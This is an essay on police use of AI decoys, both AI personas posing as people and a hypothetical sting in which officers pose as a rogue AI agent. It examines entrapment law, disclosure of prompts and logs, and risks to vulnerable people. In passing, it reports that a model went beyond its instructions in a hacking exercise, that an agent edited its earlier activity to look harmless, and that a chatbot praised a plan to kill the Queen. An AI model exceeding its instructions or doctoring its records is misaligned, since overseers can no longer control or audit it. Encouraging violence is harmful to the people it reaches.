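Someone who tells a chatbot about a planned attack might say the same things to a decoy that claimed to be an AI system. Police and security services could use language models against plotters in two ways. One is an AI persona, which is software that poses as a person, such as an invented activist. The other is a false rogue agent, where they tell the suspect that he is dealing with an AI system that no lawful operator controls. American police have already bought AI personas, but none of the published reporting on them describes a false rogue agent.

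### From Sweetie to AI personas

Police posed as invented people online long before language models could write for them. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that Memphis police used a Facebook account for a fictional protester, "Bob Smith", to connect with local activists. AI makes such accounts cheaper and more convincing, and lets a department run more of them.

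In 2013, the Dutch children's rights organisation Terre des Hommes created Sweetie, an early computer-generated decoy that looked like a ten-year-old Filipina girl on a webcam. Staff typed the messages, and the software supplied only the child's appearance. According to the organisation, about 20,000 men contacted the decoy in ten weeks, and it gave police details of 1,000 of them from 71 countries. Dutch law on grooming required a real child at the time. Parliament extended the offence to decoys in a 2018 law that took effect in March 2019.

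Many recent stings still divide the work this way. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes a Michigan case in which an officer put an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app and personally wrote the boy's messages. Police arrested a man from the Chicago area when he arrived to meet the boy. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that officers in Connecticut use software that makes them look younger. These cases show that people believe the pictures, but they don't show that a model can hold the conversation.

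Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, goes further by scanning social media for possible suspects and providing AI personas to chat with them, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025). In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* used public records to show how the company marketed it to police near the Mexican border. The personas included a lonely, divorced "radicalized" activist, a 14-year-old boy, a pimp and a college protester. Another was a 25-year-old from Michigan who had Yemeni parents and spoke a Yemeni dialect of Arabic. That persona looks the most suitable for terrorism investigations, although the reporting does not connect it with one.

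Pinal County in Arizona signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas across three types of investigation, according to Liberty Nation, a commentary site. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant for preventing human trafficking. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars and reports that the sheriff's office had made no arrests after six months, though it was following a lead in an arson case.

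404 Media reported that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests as of the summer of 2024, and later coverage does not appear to credit it with any. The company would not say how many arrests it had contributed to, so the lack of known arrests could be due to secrecy or failure. Pinal County rejected Koebler's public records request, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, for its training materials on the product. WFAE's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reported in August that a company was offering AI personas to police departments across the United States.

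Academic tests show more clearly what the software can do. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), researchers put language models into real online channels run by cybercriminals, who usually accepted them as ordinary users. But half the conversations lasted no more than three rounds, and people selling illegal services have a reason to welcome a stranger who may buy. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) reviews this and similar work and finds that it has not shown how to build a system that can draw out credible information over a longer period. A plotter would usually have more to lose than a fraudster and more reason to take his time.

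### Posing as a rogue AI agent

Security services already use false identities to deceive their targets, and posing as a rogue AI agent would be a new use of that method. French intelligence invented an arms supplier to deceive an ISIS handler, and an FBI employee posed as a Russian agent to deceive Jareh Dalke. An agency that had posed as a rogue AI agent would have good reason to keep it secret, so the absence of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

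Intelligence specialists are at least thinking about related uses of AI. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), an American think tank's report on AI in espionage, recommends, among other things, using AI to support human case officers. It also has chapters on legal ambiguities, ethical limits and oversight. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history for months and then join protesters' private chats. These personas pretend to be human rather than presenting themselves as AI agents.

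An AI persona hides that it is software, while a false rogue agent says it is software and hides that the state runs it. An officer could even write every message without a model, though he would have trouble matching a machine's speed.

This difference affects what prosecutors could charge. In several recent American ISIS stings, the charge was attempting to support a foreign terrorist organisation, which would not fit here because a rogue AI agent is not one. Conspiracy would not fit well either, because it requires an agreement between at least two people, and American federal courts do not count a government agent as one of them. Prosecutors would need an offence that a person can commit alone, such as attempting to use a bomb. In Britain, section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare for an act of terrorism, even without an accomplice.

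A suspect might also say that he never took the conversation seriously. People often write fiction and play games with chatbots, and a story about an escaped AI system sounds like fiction. Prosecutors would therefore want evidence of what the suspect did offline, such as buying materials or visiting a target.

### What is easy and what is hard

Posing as a rogue AI agent looks easy for a security service. The service can use the same models that a real rogue agent might run on, and it doesn't have to invent a home town or old comrades for a suspect to ask about. Even Hugging Face's security team could not tell from its logs who was behind the July 2026 attack.

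Supervision is harder. Suppose that each of 50 personas, the maximum in Pinal County's contract, sends ten messages a day to each of 40 people. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of those 20,000 messages would need almost 56 hours to read one day's output, which is full-time work for about seven officers. The figures other than the 50 personas are invented, but they show how quickly reading everything would use up the savings from automation. An agency that reads only a sample will miss some of the messages that matter most at a trial.

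Restraint may be harder still, because a decoy has to keep a suspect talking without encouraging him. Replika's chatbot praised Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen, and a police decoy that did the same with a suspect's plan could ruin a prosecution. Many commercial models refuse to discuss attacks at all, so an agency would probably need a version with weaker safeguards and would then have to add its own.

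Models can also go beyond their instructions, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. One agent in that exercise also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so an agency would have to keep its logs where the model could not change them.

### Entrapment in four legal systems

American courts mostly ask whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime, which lawyers call predisposition. The leading modern case is *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines with pictures of naked boys while this was still legal. After the law changed, two government agencies spent 26 months writing to him, posing as five organisations and a pen pal, all invented. He eventually ordered illegal material, and police arrested him.

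The Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. It held that prosecutors must prove the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him, and that Jacobson's earlier lawful purchase did not prove this. His correspondents had to write and post their letters, but a language model could run a similar campaign against thousands of people at once. Anything a suspect wrote after months of such messages might show only how they had influenced him.

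Not everyone accepts that predisposition is the right test. The Supreme Court was already divided over it in 1932, when a minority of the justices focused on the government's conduct (Colquitt, 2004). Defenders of civil rights tend to dislike the majority's approach because it lets prosecutors introduce damaging evidence about the defendant. Hodgen (2022), in *Resuscitating the Entrapment Defense*, argues for a new statutory test, noting that technology has made stings common and that their targets often face a risk of improper inducement.

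In England, entrapment is not a defence, but a judge can stop a trial or exclude evidence because of it. In *Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords said this depends on whether the state created the crime. A useful guide is whether the police did no more than offer the defendant an unexceptional opportunity to break the law. Looseley readily sold heroin to an undercover officer who rang him, and he lost his appeal. In a case decided at the same time, officers had offered a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin, and the Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop the prosecution.

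It would be difficult to call an offer from an escaped AI system unexceptional while such systems are rare or hypothetical, because few suspects would receive one without the state's help. The police could still argue that they had only matched what a real rogue agent would offer.

In Canada, police need a reasonable suspicion about a person, or about a precisely defined place such as a single phone number, before they offer someone a chance to commit a crime. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on this in *Ahmad* (2020), where officers had unconfirmed tips that certain phone numbers belonged to drug dealers. The court held that police may form the suspicion during the call. Ahmad's conviction stood because his answers had made the officer suspicious before the officer asked to buy drugs. In the companion case, the officer asked before having a reasonable suspicion, and the court stopped the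 prosecution.

Two years later, in *Ramelson*, the same court upheld a sting that used fake escort advertisements. It also warned that judges should consider what people do in an online space, because a broad operation can affect the privacy and free expression of many innocent users. A false rogue agent that offered help to everyone in a large extremist channel would probably fail this test, since most members may be there for propaganda and argument.

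The European Court of Human Rights set a similar limit in *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998). Two officers had asked a man with no criminal record to find them heroin, and he bought some from another person. The court found his trial unfair because the officers had not investigated him "in an essentially passive manner". It held that the public interest in fighting drug crime could not justify using evidence from police incitement. A decoy that waited for a suspect to ask for help would carry much less legal risk in Europe than one that offered it first.

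### Who induces the crime when a model writes the messages

If a genuine rogue AI agent talked someone into a crime, an American court would treat this much like pressure from a private person and would not recognise an entrapment defence. If the police ran the agent, the same messages might lead the court to dismiss the case. A defendant could therefore have a strong interest in proving that the police ran the agent.

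American case law on informants suggests that prosecutors would struggle to excuse a model's conduct by arguing that it had disobeyed the officers' proper instructions. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant had pestered a recovering addict for drugs until he agreed to find some. The Supreme Court ruled that the government "cannot make such use of an informer and then claim disassociation through ignorance". A court could easily apply the same reasoning to software, which an agency chooses, configures and switches on. The English and European tests also concentrate on the state's conduct, so an officer's good intentions would be only one consideration. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

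A related problem arises if software also chooses the suspects, which Overwatch's scanning is meant to help with. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, warns against letting AI create the justification for police action. His examples are about driving, such as a US Border Patrol program that flags vehicles whose movements look suspicious. If one system flagged a person as suspicious and another then drew incriminating statements out of him, all of the police's grounds for suspicion might have come from software. Canadian judges would want to know what an officer had reasonably suspected before the offer.

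### Prompts and logs

A judge deciding whether there was inducement needs to know what the decoy wrote and why, and the messages alone may not be enough. An instruction to offer money whenever a suspect hesitated would greatly help the defence, but it would appear only in the prompt, the text used to instruct the model. Because the same prompt can produce different replies, lawyers might also need the model's version and settings, and any drafts that an officer rejected.

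Existing disclosure rules seem broad enough to cover much of this. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the defendant. English prosecutors must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine their case or assist the defence, although a judge can let them withhold sensitive material. The European Court of Human Rights has limited this secrecy. In *Edwards and Lewis v. United Kingdom* (2004), it found two trials unfair because the judges who rejected the defendants' entrapment claims had seen relevant evidence that the defence had not.

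Agencies will still want to protect their methods. In 2017 American prosecutors dropped a case over child abuse images. The FBI had refused to reveal the full code of a hacking tool, so the judge had excluded evidence. Prosecutors could likewise have to choose between revealing an AI agent's prompt and dropping a case, because publishing the prompt would help other suspects recognise similar decoys.

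Private vendors also make oversight harder. When an elected supervisor in Pinal County asked about Overwatch, the chief deputy replied that the details were "essentially trade secrets". Criminal Legal News asks whether the logs are protected against tampering, whether detectives could leave out messages, and whether police would admit that AI had produced a lead. It notes that a Florida police department once concealed its use of a phone-tracking device by calling it a confidential source.

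### Covert sources and the duty to disclose AI

Britain has detailed rules for covert human intelligence sources, who include informants and undercover officers. The Scottish Government's code, *Covert human intelligence sources*, defines a source as a person who forms or maintains a relationship with someone to obtain information covertly, and refers to that person as "he or she". According to the Home Office factsheet *Covert Human Intelligence Sources*, an authorisation must show why the relationship is necessary and proportionate and how the operation will minimise intrusion.

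Software does not fit this definition easily, and there is no clear public ruling on whether it counts. The most natural reading may be that the officer who runs an AI persona is the source and the model is his tool. The Home Office (2022) code already tells officials who deal with people online under a false identity to consider whether they need authorisation. But this reading is harder to defend if the model befriends forty people while the officer is asleep. He would have established relationships with people whose names he did not know, and somebody would have had to decide in advance that each intrusion was proportionate.

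An agency might prefer to argue that the rules don't cover software, but this could leave it worse off. An authorisation makes the conduct lawful, and without one the agency would need another legal basis for interfering with a suspect's private life.

American agencies have some room to choose which rules apply. According to IBTimes UK's *ICE Agents Authorised to Pose as Regular Users and Spy on Americans*, leaked documents from early 2026 describe a policy of "masked engagement", under which immigration and border officers can use false accounts to befriend people or join groups. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, objected that the policy treats these activities as one step below undercover work. An AI persona that began by joining a group could drift into undercover work without anyone deciding that it should. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence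 grows as rules lag behind* (2026) describes a wider gap between American police use of AI and the rules that govern it.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are exempt, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still disclose that it is AI. The exemption thus allows an AI persona to pass as human, but an undercover operation still needs a basis in other law. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

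Article 50 matters little for a false rogue agent, since the suspect already knows or believes that he is dealing with AI, and the Act does not require anyone to reveal who is running the system. Article 5 could matter more. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation to distort his behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, and it has no general exception for the police. It is not settled whether the ban would cover a sting that led a vulnerable person into a serious crime.

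### The case for a false rogue agent

The main argument for posing as AI agents is that some plotters may talk only to software. Chail confided in his chatbot. An undercover officer posing as a fellow extremist would have had no obvious way to reach him, but a decoy posing as an AI system might have succeeded. If real rogue agents start offering help with attacks, the police will also have a reason to pose as them, so that some people looking for such an agent contact the police instead.

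Decoys of this kind could work at any hour and in many languages, and they would spare officers some long and unpleasant conversations. Much of what an informant and a suspect say to each other goes unrecorded, but a properly designed system would save every message and the instructions that produced it. A court could then judge the state's conduct more accurately than it can in many stings today. Publicity about such operations might also deter some plotters, although it would make others harder to lure.

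Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that security services need to pose as rogue AI agents. Police can already seek records from the companies that run commercial chatbots, and OpenAI may refer imminent threats to the police. If most plotters keep using familiar products, few will encounter a fake rogue agent.

### Drawing in vulnerable people

The most serious objection is that a police decoy posing as an AI system on the run could attract people who are deluded rather than dangerous, and make some of them worse. According to his father's lawsuit, a similar story led Jonathan Gavalas to go out armed to rescue a chatbot he believed was captive.

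Human undercover officers have already entrapped people they were investigating. In 2013 John Nuttall and Amanda Korody, a poor couple in British Columbia who were recovering from heroin addiction, planted what they thought were bombs outside the provincial parliament. Undercover police had spent months with them, pressing them towards a workable plan and giving Nuttall religious advice. A jury convicted them, but in 2016 the judge ruled that the police had entrapped them and remarked that "the world has enough terrorists". An appeal court upheld her decision in 2018.

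The problem gets worse when decoys contact many people, because most of those who say something incriminating will probably not be planning an attack. Suppose an agency's decoys contact 100,000 people, ten of whom are planning an attack, and nine of the ten say something incriminating. If just one in 1,000 of the others does the same, out of bravado, loneliness or confusion, the agency will have about 109 suspects, only nine of whom are plotters. These numbers are invented, but attackers are so rare that almost any realistic figures would give a similar result.

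The usual reply is that police should approach only people they already suspect, and let the suspect raise the subject of violence. That would remove most of the 100 mistaken suspects and would also suit the Canadian and European courts. But it would not protect someone like Nuttall, whom the police suspected before they approached him. To protect people like him, an officer or a clinician would have to read the conversation and be willing to end it, though mental illness is hard to judge from text.

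Police might also use the technology on nonviolent people. Overwatch's marketing included personas for engaging protesters, and Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that he was "not concerned about college protesters". Requiring a court order for each target would reduce this risk, but the secrecy in Pinal County shows that outsiders may learn little about whether police follow the rules.

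### Models that go too far, and decoys that meet

Requiring an officer to approve every message would reduce the risk of a model exceeding its instructions, but it would also remove much of the speed and low cost that make AI attractive, and a tired officer might approve drafts without reading them carefully. As a compromise, the model could handle small talk and hand over to an officer when the suspect mentions violence, money or materials. But the model itself might have to recognise when to hand over, and small talk can also be a form of pressure, as the long friendships in some FBI stings were.

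Agencies could also end up investigating one another. In 2017, police officers in Detroit were posing as drug dealers when officers from another precinct, who did not realise they were police, ordered them to the ground, and a fight broke out. Software would make such encounters much more common. If three agencies each ran 20 personas in a forum with 40 real plotters, a persona that approached people at random would be as likely to reach another agency's persona as a real plotter. Each agency's software might report the other's persona as a promising suspect, and the two personas could encourage each other for weeks.

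A shared register of decoys would prevent many of these encounters, and American police already have systems for checking whether their operations overlap. The register would work less well between countries, because intelligence services are reluctant to reveal their false identities even to allies. It would also miss decoys run by private citizens. Amateur groups run their own stings against suspected child abusers, and *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks* (Watford, 2026) reports warnings from law enforcement officials that these groups' tactics can jeopardise criminal investigations. Anyone with a downloaded model could similarly set up a decoy posing as a rogue AI agent.

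Such decoys could also confuse investigators looking for real rogue agents. If governments had been running false rogue agents in July 2026, the people investigating the Hugging Face attack would have had one more explanation to rule out. An agency could limit the confusion by using its decoy only in private conversations and never letting it access anyone else's computers. It could also tell a body such as the AI Security Institute about the operation in confidence, though every extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

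Posing as a rogue AI agent is easiest to defend when the police already have grounds to suspect a particular person, that person seeks an AI system's help with an attack, and an officer reads each reply before it is sent. Such an operation would be small and cost about as much as an ordinary sting. A decoy that sent offers to thousands of strangers would be far cheaper per person, but in much of Europe and in Canada a jury might never hear the evidence.
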